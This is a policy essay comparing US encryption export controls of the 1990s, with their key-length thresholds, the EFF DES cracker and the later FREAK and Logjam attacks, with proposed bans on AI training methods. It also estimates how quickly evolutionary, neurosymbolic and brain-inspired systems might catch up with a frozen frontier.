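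On 30 December 1996 the U.S. government moved export control of all non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), also let companies export products with 56-bit keys until the end of 1998, but only if they committed to "key recovery". This meant developing or marketing products that let officials with legal authority read a message without the user's cooperation. The government was using a limit on current products to influence the design of later ones. Exporters had to renew the permission every six months by showing that they were following an approved plan.

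In 1998 the Wassenaar states agreed on common limits and exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. The United States adopted those changes on 14 January 2000 and went much further. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to any non-government user, usually after a single technical review. Programmers who published their source code for anyone to use only had to notify the government. Most sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and the embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place.

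The key-length thresholds have stayed the same for decades but lost most of their effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length*, a guidance page for exporters, still gives 56 bits as the point above which export controls cover a symmetric cipher, but broad exceptions let most commercial products through.

### How long a search takes

By the time the government eased the 40-bit limit, a researcher and a student had already broken 40-bit keys. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA found a 40-bit RC4 key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one with a single $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in 15 days. Trying every 56-bit key at that speed would have taken about 2,750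 years, which helps to explain why the National Research Council thought 56-bit DES was good enough for most commercial users.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, showed that it wasn't. The group and its partners had built a machine with more than 1,800 custom chips that tested about 90 billion DES keys a second. The whole project cost less than $250,000, mostly for research and design, according to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*. Dividing the number of possible keys by that speed gives the time for a complete search:

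| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years |

EFF designed the machine for DES, so the other rows show what equally fast hardware could do against other ciphers. The actual search took 56 hours because the machine happened to find the key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. On average it would need to try half, which takes between four and five days. EFF's *Cracking DES* records that six months later the machine, working with nearly 100,000 personal computers over the internet, found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

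EFF's machine was about 100,000 times as fast as the student's computer and cost three times as much, although the comparison is rough because the two ciphers differ. Ordinary progress in chips over those two and a half years would have made a computer perhaps three times as fast. Most of the gain came from building chips that only tested DES keys. Anyone who had set the limit by extrapolating the speed of general-purpose computers would have badly underestimated how fast keys could be tested.

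The encryption limit became too strict as hardware got faster, whereas a compute limit on AI becomes too lax as algorithms improve. A 56-bit cipher protects less every year, so the products that companies could freely export became less useful to customers. When the government was slow to raise the limit, software companies lost sales and complained loudly. Developers who benefit from a delay in lowering a compute limit have no reason to mention it.

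### Why one number was not enough

Key length is a good measure of strength only when an attacker can do little better than try every key. That is roughly true of a good symmetric cipher, such as DES, in which sender and recipient share one key. It is not true of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a related secret key can read it. In RSA, a widely used public-key system, the published key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and an attacker who finds the primes can work out the secret key.

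For example, the number 3,233 is 12 bits long, and there are 4,096 possible 12-bit strings. An attacker who knows that 3,233 is the product of two primes can find the primes by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. She needs only 16 divisions to reach 53, which goes in exactly 61 times.

Mathematicians have much faster methods for large numbers. The work needed by the best published one, the number field sieve, grows roughly as

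> exp[1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

where N is the number to be factored and ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, going from a 512-bit to a 1,024-bit number multiplies the work by about 7 million. That sounds like a lot, but adding just 23 bits to a symmetric key does slightly more.

A public-key system can also use elliptic curves, which are sets of points that a computer can combine by fixed rules. The best general attack takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points. A 112-bit curve has about 2¹¹² points, so breaking it takes about 2⁵⁶ steps, roughly as much work as trying every DES key.

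The control lists therefore needed separate limits:

| Kind of cipher | Example | The control covers keys above |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | DES | 56 bits |
| Public-key, using factoring | RSA | 512 bits |
| Public-key, using powers of numbers | Diffie–Hellman | 512 bits |
| Public-key, using elliptic curves | Elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman | 112 bits |

Conversions between RSA and DES key lengths were debatable. In 1996 a National Research Council committee suggested an RSA key of about 1,024 bits to protect a 56-bit DES key, which included a margin for better attacks in future.

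### Post-quantum ciphers

All four limits are based on attacks by ordinary computers. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could use Shor's algorithm to factor numbers quickly and to break Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curve cryptography. Somewhat longer keys would not help much. Cryptographers have therefore developed post-quantum ciphers, which rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum method solves quickly.

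Post-quantum ciphers are the closest parallel in the history of encryption controls to a new AI paradigm. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019), the algorithms on the Wassenaar list had not changed since 1998, and commercial products were already using post-quantum ciphers that no Wassenaar control covered. In December 2018 the Wassenaar states agreed to add these ciphers to the list, and the United States added them to its own controls on 23 May 2019.

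Until 2019, American export rules covered ciphers with more than 56 bits of symmetric key length, "or equivalent". That year, a new rule replaced "or equivalent" with "described security algorithm", because methods for comparing the strength of older ciphers and post-quantum ones "are not settled". A 1,024-bit RSA key is much stronger than a 56-bit DES key against an ordinary computer but may be weaker against a large quantum computer, so any conversion depends on which kind of computer the attacker has. The phrase "or any equivalent architecture" would cause more trouble in an AI law, since cryptographers at least agree that "equivalent" refers to the work of breaking the cipher.

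A "described security algorithm" is now anything on a list. The list keeps the limits of 56, 512 and 112 bits and adds public-key ciphers that rely on one of three problems:

- finding the shortest or closest distances in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions;
- finding a certain kind of map between two elliptic curves;
- decoding a message from a random error-correcting code.

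These additions have no minimum key length. Without an agreed measure of strength, the drafters named methods instead, which brings the same difficulties as naming a family of neural networks. In 2022 two mathematicians broke SIKE, the text's example of a cipher based on maps between curves, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The text still covered SIKE afterwards, though people no longer thought it was strong. It would not cover a future cipher that relied on a problem other than the three listed, however strong that cipher was.

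The list had also omitted some ciphers from the start. Robert McEliece published a cipher based on error-correcting codes in 1978, twenty years before the Wassenaar states set their limits. The omission did little harm, partly because McEliece's cipher needs very large keys and few people used it. Public-key ciphers also usually protect only a short key, which a symmetric cipher then uses to encrypt the message. A product that combined a post-quantum cipher with a 128-bit symmetric one already exceeded the 56-bit limit.

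The overlap worked because the control covers a product if any one of its ciphers is on the list. The 2020 rule on geospatial software and the first half of the sample clause apply only if a project meets every condition. Drafters could make a method-defined ban more durable by joining its triggers with "or", but a ban on projects that use "a transformer or reinforcement learning" would cover far more harmless work than a ban on projects that use both.

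Updating a definition also creates work for everyone who relies on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page still quotes the phrase that the 2019 rule removed and does not mention post-quantum ciphers. A September 2020 rule accidentally put the old phrase back into one paragraph of the control list, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) corrected the error in December. The Wassenaar states revise their lists annually, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports the latest updates. A law that only a legislature can amend would not have this regular schedule for revision.

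### What the weak versions left behind

The controls applied only to exports, but they also weakened encryption in the United States. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption, while its free download used 40-bit keys because people abroad could get it. The free version was more convenient, so many more Americans used it. Other companies sold one product with weak encryption everywhere, because marketing and supporting two versions cost much more than writing them.

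Some developers removed more than the law required. Kerberos is a program that checks the identity of users on a network, which the export rules largely allowed. It also contained a little code for keeping messages secret, and both functions used the same DES module. To avoid breaking the rules, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the encryption code, including the code it needed to check identities. Developers facing prison for crossing an unclear line in an AI law would probably be at least as cautious.

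The weak ciphers remained in software for many years after the rules ended. Software for secure web connections had to include "export" options so that American servers could connect with foreign browsers. Many servers still accepted these options in 2015, when researchers found two ways to exploit them.

The FREAK attack exploited export-grade RSA. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the ciphers it can use. An attacker in the middle could change this list to request export-grade RSA, and a server that still supported it replied with a 512-bit key. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted the key although they had not requested it. The attacker then had to factor a 512-bit number, which took researchers a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. When they announced FREAK in March 2015, about 37% of the web servers with browser-trusted certificates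 were vulnerable.

Logjam, announced two months later, attacked Diffie–Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line using a large prime number. The flaw was in the rules for secure connections, so even browsers that followed them correctly were vulnerable. After a week of calculations on a single 512-bit prime, researchers could break any connection that used it in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites accepted the export option, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, so one week of work exposed about 7% of the top million sites.

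The export rules of 1992 weakened websites in 2015, which nobody had expected. This happened because the rules required a weaker version of a product, which developers then had to support for years so that old and new software would work together. A ban on a training method would not necessarily have this effect, but it could if the law allowed developers to sell a restricted version of a banned system, because businesses would build that version into their own software and keep it running after the law changed.

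### Why the controls gave way

Most of the pressure on the controls came from the availability of foreign encryption products and from American companies. By March 1996 a survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide. EFF reported that in late 1997 the survey found DES in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones. Supporters of the controls answered that few foreign companies offered encryption inside general-purpose software, such as word processors, which most people were more likely to use than a separate security program. The National Research Council's committee thought both sides had a point. It found that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, but it could not tell how much of the slow uptake was due to a general lack of interest in security.

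American law normally required officials to consider whether buyers could get the same goods elsewhere, but in 1996 President Clinton exempted encryption from that requirement. He said that exports could harm national security even where comparable products appeared to be available abroad, and that discussing their availability publicly could reveal secrets.

Foreign supply would also undermine a national ban on AI methods, but probably more slowly. In the 1990s an encryption program fitted on a floppy disk, and a competent programmer could write one from a published description. The largest AI training runs need far more hardware, so governments can find them more easily and fewer countries can carry them out. Once a model exists, though, anyone with its weights can copy them like any other file, and distillation can transfer much of its ability to another model with relatively little compute.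 A ban on methods is therefore weaker once the first dangerous system exists.

Commercial pressure against controls is at least as strong in AI. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and the committee feared that overly strict controls would create strong foreign competitors. AI companies already make the same argument about China. But the software companies of the 1990s had an unusual advantage, because stronger encryption also protected banks, shops and private citizens from criminals. The committee recommended looser controls partly to make the country more secure. AI companies can argue that defenders need the best models, but supporters of a ban think those models are the danger.

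Courts were a third source of pressure. The 1996 rule controlled encryption source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book, so EFF published the plans for its DES machine only on paper. The government argued that it controlled software because of what it could do, not because of any information it conveyed. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules for source code violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

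These cases would matter much more for a law that stopped researchers from publishing a training algorithm than for a law against running the algorithm on 20,000 chips to build an agent, which is an activity rather than a publication. The sample clause forbids training and building, so it is easier to defend in court than the encryption rules were. It would still leave anyone free to publish a new method the ban did not cover.

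Faster hardware made 40-bit and 56-bit keys too weak for careful customers, which strengthened the companies' complaints. Cheaper chips would let more AI developers afford a banned training run, but they would not make the terms "transformer" or "reinforcement learning" out of date.

New mathematics had almost nothing to do with the relaxation of export controls in 2000. It did leave a gap in the control list, which regulators filled nineteen years later, with little sign of harm in between. New techniques would probably matter more to a ban on AI methods, because AI developers can adopt a new architecture as soon as it scores better on their tests. Cryptographers are slower to trust a new cipher, and by 1996 DES had undergone twenty years of public scrutiny.

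### Where the comparison breaks down

Trying every key of a well-designed symmetric cipher takes 2ᵏ trials for a k-bit key, so an official can convert a proposed limit into days and dollars, as in the table above. No such formula connects a training method with the danger of the resulting system. A regulator who knows that a developer used RL on a transformer with 10²⁵ operations cannot tell from this how likely the model is to deceive its users or to break into a power grid.

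Key length gives only an upper limit on strength. The National Research Council's committee described a British product that accepted keys of 1 to 78 characters, recommended at least six, and ignored case. Six characters chosen from 26 letters and 10 digits give about 2 billion possibilities, equivalent to a 31-bit key, and EFF's machine could have tried them all in a fortieth of a second. The cipher's official key length would have been the same whatever the user typed. Key length is a simple measure and can still miss a product's main weakness, so training compute is likely to miss a good deal more.

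Encryption was also much easier to inspect. To check that a program used an approved cipher, the State Department sent the company some test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its program and returned the result, which had to match the officials' own answer. A cipher has exactly one correct output for each key and message, so the test was quick and hard to dispute. An AI system has no correct output that would prove how its developers trained it. An inspector has to see the code and the records, and even then may not be able to tell whether the method counts as RL.

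Officials had more difficulty controlling what a product could become. They claimed authority over programs that contained no encryption but let users plug it in, although the rules did not mention such programs. One large American company could not find a sensible way to sell a modular product under that policy, so its domestic customers got weaker encryption than they would otherwise have had. The Sanders–Casar wording on easily modified systems raises the same problem.

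The largest difference from a ban on AI development is that the encryption rules restricted only the export of finished products that companies wanted to sell openly, and never forbade anyone to develop anything. Companies had to go to the government before exporting, which gave officials a steady supply of information. A ban on AI development would apply inside laboratories, to work that a company may never intend to release, and nobody would have a commercial reason to ask for a review. The encryption rules therefore show how a technical definition becomes outdated, but they provide little evidence on whether a government could enforce a ban on building something.

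The encryption controls also had a different purpose from a ban on AI development. Senior intelligence officials accepted that strong encryption would spread eventually, and they wanted to delay it. The controls partly succeeded at this, and the National Research Council recommended keeping some of them to "buy time" for the agencies to adapt. The controls did nothing to stop the major powers, which wrote their own ciphers. The United States lost some intelligence because of a few strong ciphers in foreign hands, but people who fear superintelligence think that a single failure could be irreversible, and the major powers are the most likely to build it.

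## How soon evolutionary, neurosymbolic or brain-inspired systems could fall outside a ban

The encryption rules survived a nineteen-year gap in their lists, but a gap in a ban on AI methods could matter much sooner if a method outside the ban caught up with the banned one while the wording stayed the same.

Such a system poses a problem for the ban only if it falls outside the ban's wording and is capable enough to be a threat. A chess program from the 1990s falls outside the sample clause but threatens nobody. An agent that can attack a power grid is dangerous, but the clause already covers it if it is a transformer trained with RL. Announced alternatives to large language models often meet only one of the two conditions, because they do only a single task well or turn out to contain a language model.

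### Evolutionary search over programs

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate programs, alters some of them, scores the results and builds the next generation from the best. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a large language model to alter the programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the model rewrites some of the better programs, and an evaluator that the user typically provides scores each new version. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the discovery happens entirely while the model is in use, without the model being trained on the problem.

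AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method since 1969. It also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models, which cut training time by about 1%.

Running AlphaEvolve does not involve training a model, so a laboratory that used it with an existing model would not break the first half of the sample clause. But AlphaEvolve still depends on transformers trained with RL to write its programs. An early enough ban on training such models would have left it without a model to do this, and a later ban would limit it to the models that existed by then. The Gemini result also brings AlphaEvolve close to the half of the clause about self-improvement, since AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models.

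Anyone can now run a similar search. *CodeEvolve* (2025) published all of its software and tested it with open-weight models, which people can download and keep. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites two newer systems from March 2026, EvoX and KernelFoundry. Even if a government stopped all new training, people could still search this way with existing models.

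The need for a score limits what they could achieve. The user has to supply a problem statement, an initial program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A system that needs this much guidance is a long way from an agent that pursues its own plans. The limit is less reassuring for tasks that are easy to score, such as breaking into a computer, where an attempt either works or fails.

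Evolutionary search without a language model would fall outside almost any ban worded in terms of neural networks or RL, but it would also be much weaker. If a program has 100 symbols, each drawn from a set of 50, and an improvement requires changing two particular symbols in a particular way, there are 4,950 pairs of positions and 49 × 49 = 2,401 ways to change each pair. A random search therefore has almost 12 million possibilities to try. A language model that proposes the right change once in 1,000 attempts would need about 12,000 times fewer attempts. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but savings of this kind are why researchers put a language model inside the loop. In 2020 a Google project called AutoML-Zero evolved learning algorithms from basic arithmetic with no language model, and it rediscovered small neural networks that researchers had been using for decades.

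### Neurosymbolic systems

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with software that follows explicit rules. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), for example, a rule engine derives every fact it can from the statement of a geometry problem. If those facts don't solve the problem, a small transformer adds an extra point or line, and the engine runs again. The transformer learned by imitating about 100 million computer-generated proofs, without RL, so the sample clause would not cover it.

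Researchers have since compared AlphaGeometry with systems that have no learned part at all, on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| System | Neural network? | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's rule engine alone | No | 14 |
| Rule engine plus Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Transformer | 25 |
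| HAGeo (2025), with hand-written rules for adding points | No | 28 |

A ban defined by neural networks would not cover HAGeo, which beats the system that uses a transformer. But HAGeo fails the capability test because it can only do plane geometry. Mathematicians have complete rules for deriving one geometrical fact from another, but nobody has comparable rules for running a business or negotiating a contract. This is the main reason language models displaced rule-based software in such areas.

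AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covers more of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof has a transformer with 3 billion weights at its core and learned by RL, receiving a reward for each proof that Lean accepted. Because it chooses a series of proof steps towards a goal, it meets every condition in the first half of the sample clause.

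A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. This showed that the rule-checking software was not essential to the ability. The software still helps catch mistakes, and newer systems such as Harmonic's Aristotle use it, but Aristotle also relies on a large transformer. A ban on training transformers by RL would be most likely to cover the neurosymbolic systems with the broadest abilities.

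### Brain-inspired systems

People use "brain-inspired" for systems that have little in common. Spiking networks imitate the way nerve cells signal. An artificial spiking neuron adds up its inputs, loses some of the total at each step, and sends a signal only when the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a neuron that keeps half its total between steps and receives 0.6 at each step reaches totals of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so it signals at the third step. Between signals it does almost nothing, which could save a lot of energy on suitable chips.

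In September 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented SpikingBrain, a pair of spiking language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. They built the smaller one by converting Qwen, an open transformer from Alibaba, and training it further. SpikingBrain uses a form of linear attention, so a court would face the same dispute as with the linear transformer. A ban on training language models would cover it however the court ruled.

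The chips for spiking networks may raise a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues propose tracking AI chips worldwide, and they say inspectors could recognise current ones by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised parts for multiplying tables of numbers. The chips in Intel's Hala Point, a research machine with 1.15 billion artificial neurons, have neither feature. Nobody has trained a leading model on such hardware, but a ban that relied on counting ordinary AI chips would not detect an attempt to do so.

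Small recursive models attracted attention in 2025 because they outscored many much larger models on some puzzles. Samsung's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and improves its answer by passing it repeatedly through the same small network. Its author reported that it solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Many large language models scored lower at the time, though language models have since overtaken it. The model falls outside the sample clause because it involves neither RL nor an agent, and it took so little compute to train that no proposed compute limit would cover it either. But developers have to train a separate version for each kind of puzzle, and the one that solves Sudoku cannot do anything else.

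Brain-inspired design may have contributed less to these models' performance than the publicity suggested. A predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, had two parts that ran at different speeds, like processes in the cortex. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that a plain transformer of similar size did about as well in the same setup.

Brain emulation would copy a brain instead of training anything. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and a simulation based on it correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. An emulation would meet none of the triggers in the sample clause, but it seems much further from mattering than the other systems here.

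Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes the most worrying argument about this group, although it concerns a system nobody has built. In his account, most of the human brain starts with almost no knowledge and learns through one fairly simple general algorithm, while a smaller, older part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate rewards such as the pleasure of eating. He expects researchers to work out this algorithm eventually, and thinks it might need so little hardware that a small group could build human-level AI and, soon after, more capable systems.

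The brain shows that learning can be far more data-efficient than current AI training. A person who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 150 million by age 20, while Meta trained Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many. Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison to argue that much more data-efficient algorithms probably exist. But the comparison overstates the gap, because a child also learns from sight and touch and starts with whatever evolution built in. It also doesn't tell us how long researchers would need to find such algorithms.

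Byrnes describes the brain's method as a kind of reinforcement learning (RL) in which the learner also builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. The sample clause would miss a system built this way because the clause names transformers. A ban on RL agents of any architecture would cover the system, and so would the *Science* proposal on long-term planning agents, if the system counted as sufficiently capable.

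| System | Language model inside? | RL in its training? | First half of the sample clause | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve and successors | Yes | Usually, when developers trained the model | Covers training the model but not running the search | Problems with an automatic score |
| HAGeo | No | No | Outside | Plane geometry |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | Covered | Formal mathematics |
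| SpikingBrain | Yes | Not required | Disputable if its makers add RL | General text |
| Tiny Recursive Model | No | No | Outside | One kind of puzzle at a time |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | No | Yes | Outside | Potentially everything, if someone builds it |

### How fast methods improve

None of the existing systems in the table is both clearly outside the clause and generally capable, so how soon one will be depends on how fast such systems improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the speed of algorithmic progress. Based on results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute a model needed to predict standard collections of text equally well halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

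If the compute needed halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. The central estimate gives a factor of 2.7, which people usually round to three, and the interval runs from 1.8 to 6.4. At the central rate, a training run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 1.4 × 10²⁴ in two years.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the transformer gave the same improvement as using 7.2 times as much compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, although the interval is very wide, from 3.3 to 45.7.

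*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes a less even process. It attributes 72% of measured gains at 2023 levels of compute to the change from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to transformers. That share is measured on a logarithmic scale, so if all the gains together came to a factor of 1,000, the change to transformers would account for a factor of about 145 (1,000 to the power 0.72) and everything else for a factor of about 7. Ho and colleagues' figures give the transformer only about 20% on the same kind of scale.

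The gains also depend heavily on the scale of training. To match a transformer trained with only 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the tested innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of just 7.9. A new architecture could therefore look unremarkable in a small laboratory but prove to be a breakthrough at a scale the laboratory cannot afford. A compute limit might delay such a discovery, whereas a ban that only named methods would let large companies test the new design on all their chips.

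Algorithmic discoveries have often needed little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training techniques used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. Nine needed a negligible number of operations. About half would have been possible even if a regulator had capped each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or had limited each developer to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

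The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring only training runs above 10²² FLOP, 250 times as much, and letting people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at full speed could repeat the transformer experiments in about 42 minutes.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether a technique still helps in large models, which often take much more compute. Barnett also found that, among techniques that needed more than negligible compute, the amount used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and strict limits might then slow discovery noticeably. But he counted only pre-training techniques, and he notes that post-training techniques may take less compute to develop.

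Once one laboratory proves that a method works, others can follow quickly. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It said it had used RL but kept the training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model 69 days later, and on 20 January 2025 it released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored about as well as o1 on a test of competition mathematics. DeepSeek already had a strong base model and thousands of chips, so it was adding a step to a familiar process, and copying a completely new paradigm might take longer. Still, DeepSeek took about four months, less than the nine it took for a rival design to appear outside the geospatial rule.

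### A simple model of catching up

Suppose a ban takes effect and the best covered models stop improving. Call their capability the frozen frontier. An uncovered method can reach the same capability only with g times as much compute, but researchers improve it r-fold a year. After t years it needs g ÷ rᵗ times as much, and it draws level when that equals 1. Taking logarithms gives

> t = ln g ÷ ln r

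With g = 100 and r = 3, the time is ln 100 ÷ ln 3 = 4.61 ÷ 1.10, or 4.2 years. If researchers also make one advance as large as the transformer, worth a factor of 7.2, the gap shrinks to 100 ÷ 7.2 = 13.9 and the time to 2.4 years.

| Gap g | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 11.4 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
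| 10,000 | 22.7 years | 13.3 years | 8.4 years | 5.7 years |

Widening the gap from 100-fold to 10,000-fold only doubles the time needed to close it. But the rate at which it closes matters a great deal, and that is the number researchers know least about. Across the whole of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval for the halving time, a 100-fold gap closes in 2.5 to 7.9 years.

Even that range may be too narrow, because those figures mostly describe well-funded mainstream methods. Ho and colleagues tried to measure the rate for models other than transformers, which is closer to what the formula requires. The central halving time was almost the same, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean the methods were getting worse, so the data do not establish that they were improving.

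The version with one large advance also counts some progress twice, since the threefold rate already includes the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth about 22,000 times as much compute, though they never observed a gain that large directly. Removing the transformer's factor of 7.2 leaves about 3,000 over nine years, or 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gap takes 5.2 years to close without another advance as large as the transformer, and just under 3 years with one.

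If progress comes mainly in jumps, an average rate is misleading. Suppose the transformer accounted for 72% of that 22,000-fold gain (the share and the total come from different studies). Ordinary improvement would then account for only a factor of 16 over nine years, or about 1.4-fold a year, and closing a 100-fold gap at that rate would take about 15 years. The transformer would account for a factor of more than 1,000, so a new method that made a jump of that size would pass the frozen frontier immediately. A regulator could see almost no movement for a decade and then have no time to react.

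### What would break the model

The formula makes several other assumptions, and most of them can fail in either direction.

| Assumption | What could break it | Effect on the 4.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier stays frozen | Covered methods keep improving in secret or abroad | Longer, but the ban has already failed |
| Danger starts at the frozen frontier | It starts at a capability that needs ten times as much compute | 6.3 years |
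| Chips do not get cheaper | Compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, the rate Barnett cites | 3.4 years for the same budget |
| Uncovered developers may use as much compute as the old frontier did | A separate limit allows them only a tenth as much | 6.3 years |
| Researchers get no help from existing models | Models that predate the ban do research or supply training data | Shorter |
| One number describes capability | The new method is strong at some tasks and weak at others | Earlier for some dangers, later for others |

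The assumption about existing models may be the weakest. The first half of the sample clause forbids training but not running existing models, so a laboratory could use its old agents to write and test thousands of designs for an uncovered architecture. It is doubtful that this would count as an AI system improving itself, because the agents would be improving something unrelated to them. The Beijing statement would cover this better, unless people approved and assisted the work. An uncovered model could also learn from an old model's outputs through distillation, which would narrow the gap itself.

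The assumption that capability can be measured on a single scale affects which systems to watch. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, but the people who drafted a ban may fear a system that breaks into computers. A method could be very bad at conversation and still be very good at finding weaknesses in software. It would not need to match a leading chatbot to pose that danger, so the relevant gap might already be small.

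Legislators should therefore not write the four-year figure into a law as a deadline. The formula is more useful for comparing policies. A ban that covered twice as many methods but left an alternative with a 100-fold gap legal would not change the estimate. Slowing that alternative's improvement from threefold to twofold a year would add nearly two and a half years.

### Would a ban push researchers towards other methods?

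How fast a method outside the ban improves depends partly on the ban itself. If a law prohibits the most promising method, some of the people who worked on it will try others.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Barnett work, wants wider restrictions than a ban on machine learning. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well as compute. Ordinary progress would let people build dangerous AI with fewer and fewer chips, until consumer computers were enough. A single invention could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities with little warning. And other paradigms could succeed with much less compute, which would make limits on compute useless. Their draft therefore covers "other artificial intelligence paradigms" and mentions brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms, connectomics (mapping the wiring of brains) and old-fashioned rule-based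 AI as areas it might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

The other draft, *Article VIII*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. Its restricted research includes all "computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning". On its face, that would require monitoring someone who studies better rules for a tax-advice program. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It is therefore less likely to cover harmless work, but someone has to judge where an unproven line of research is heading. Even familiar categories can fail quickly. A footnote in the wider draft gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, which does not fit cleanly into today's scheme of pre-training, post-training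 and use.

Neither draft includes an explicit claim that a ban on machine learning alone would push researchers towards the methods it left out. Barnett comes closer, since he thinks limits on compute could plausibly shift research towards techniques that need less of it. The same reasoning applies to a ban that names methods, perhaps more strongly, because the people affected would still need to earn a living and would have skills that transfer. An engineer who can train a transformer on 20,000 chips could learn to train a Mamba model in a few weeks.

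The counter-argument is that a ban also takes away what makes research productive. Investors who could no longer profit from the leading method might leave the field, students might choose other subjects, and chips might go to other uses. Losing chips would matter in particular because more compute lets researchers run more experiments to validate their ideas, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper cites *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that breakthroughs have come more often from simple methods that use growing amounts of compute than from knowledge that people built in by hand. On that view, a researcher with a good idea but only eight chips would usually fail to make a breakthrough.

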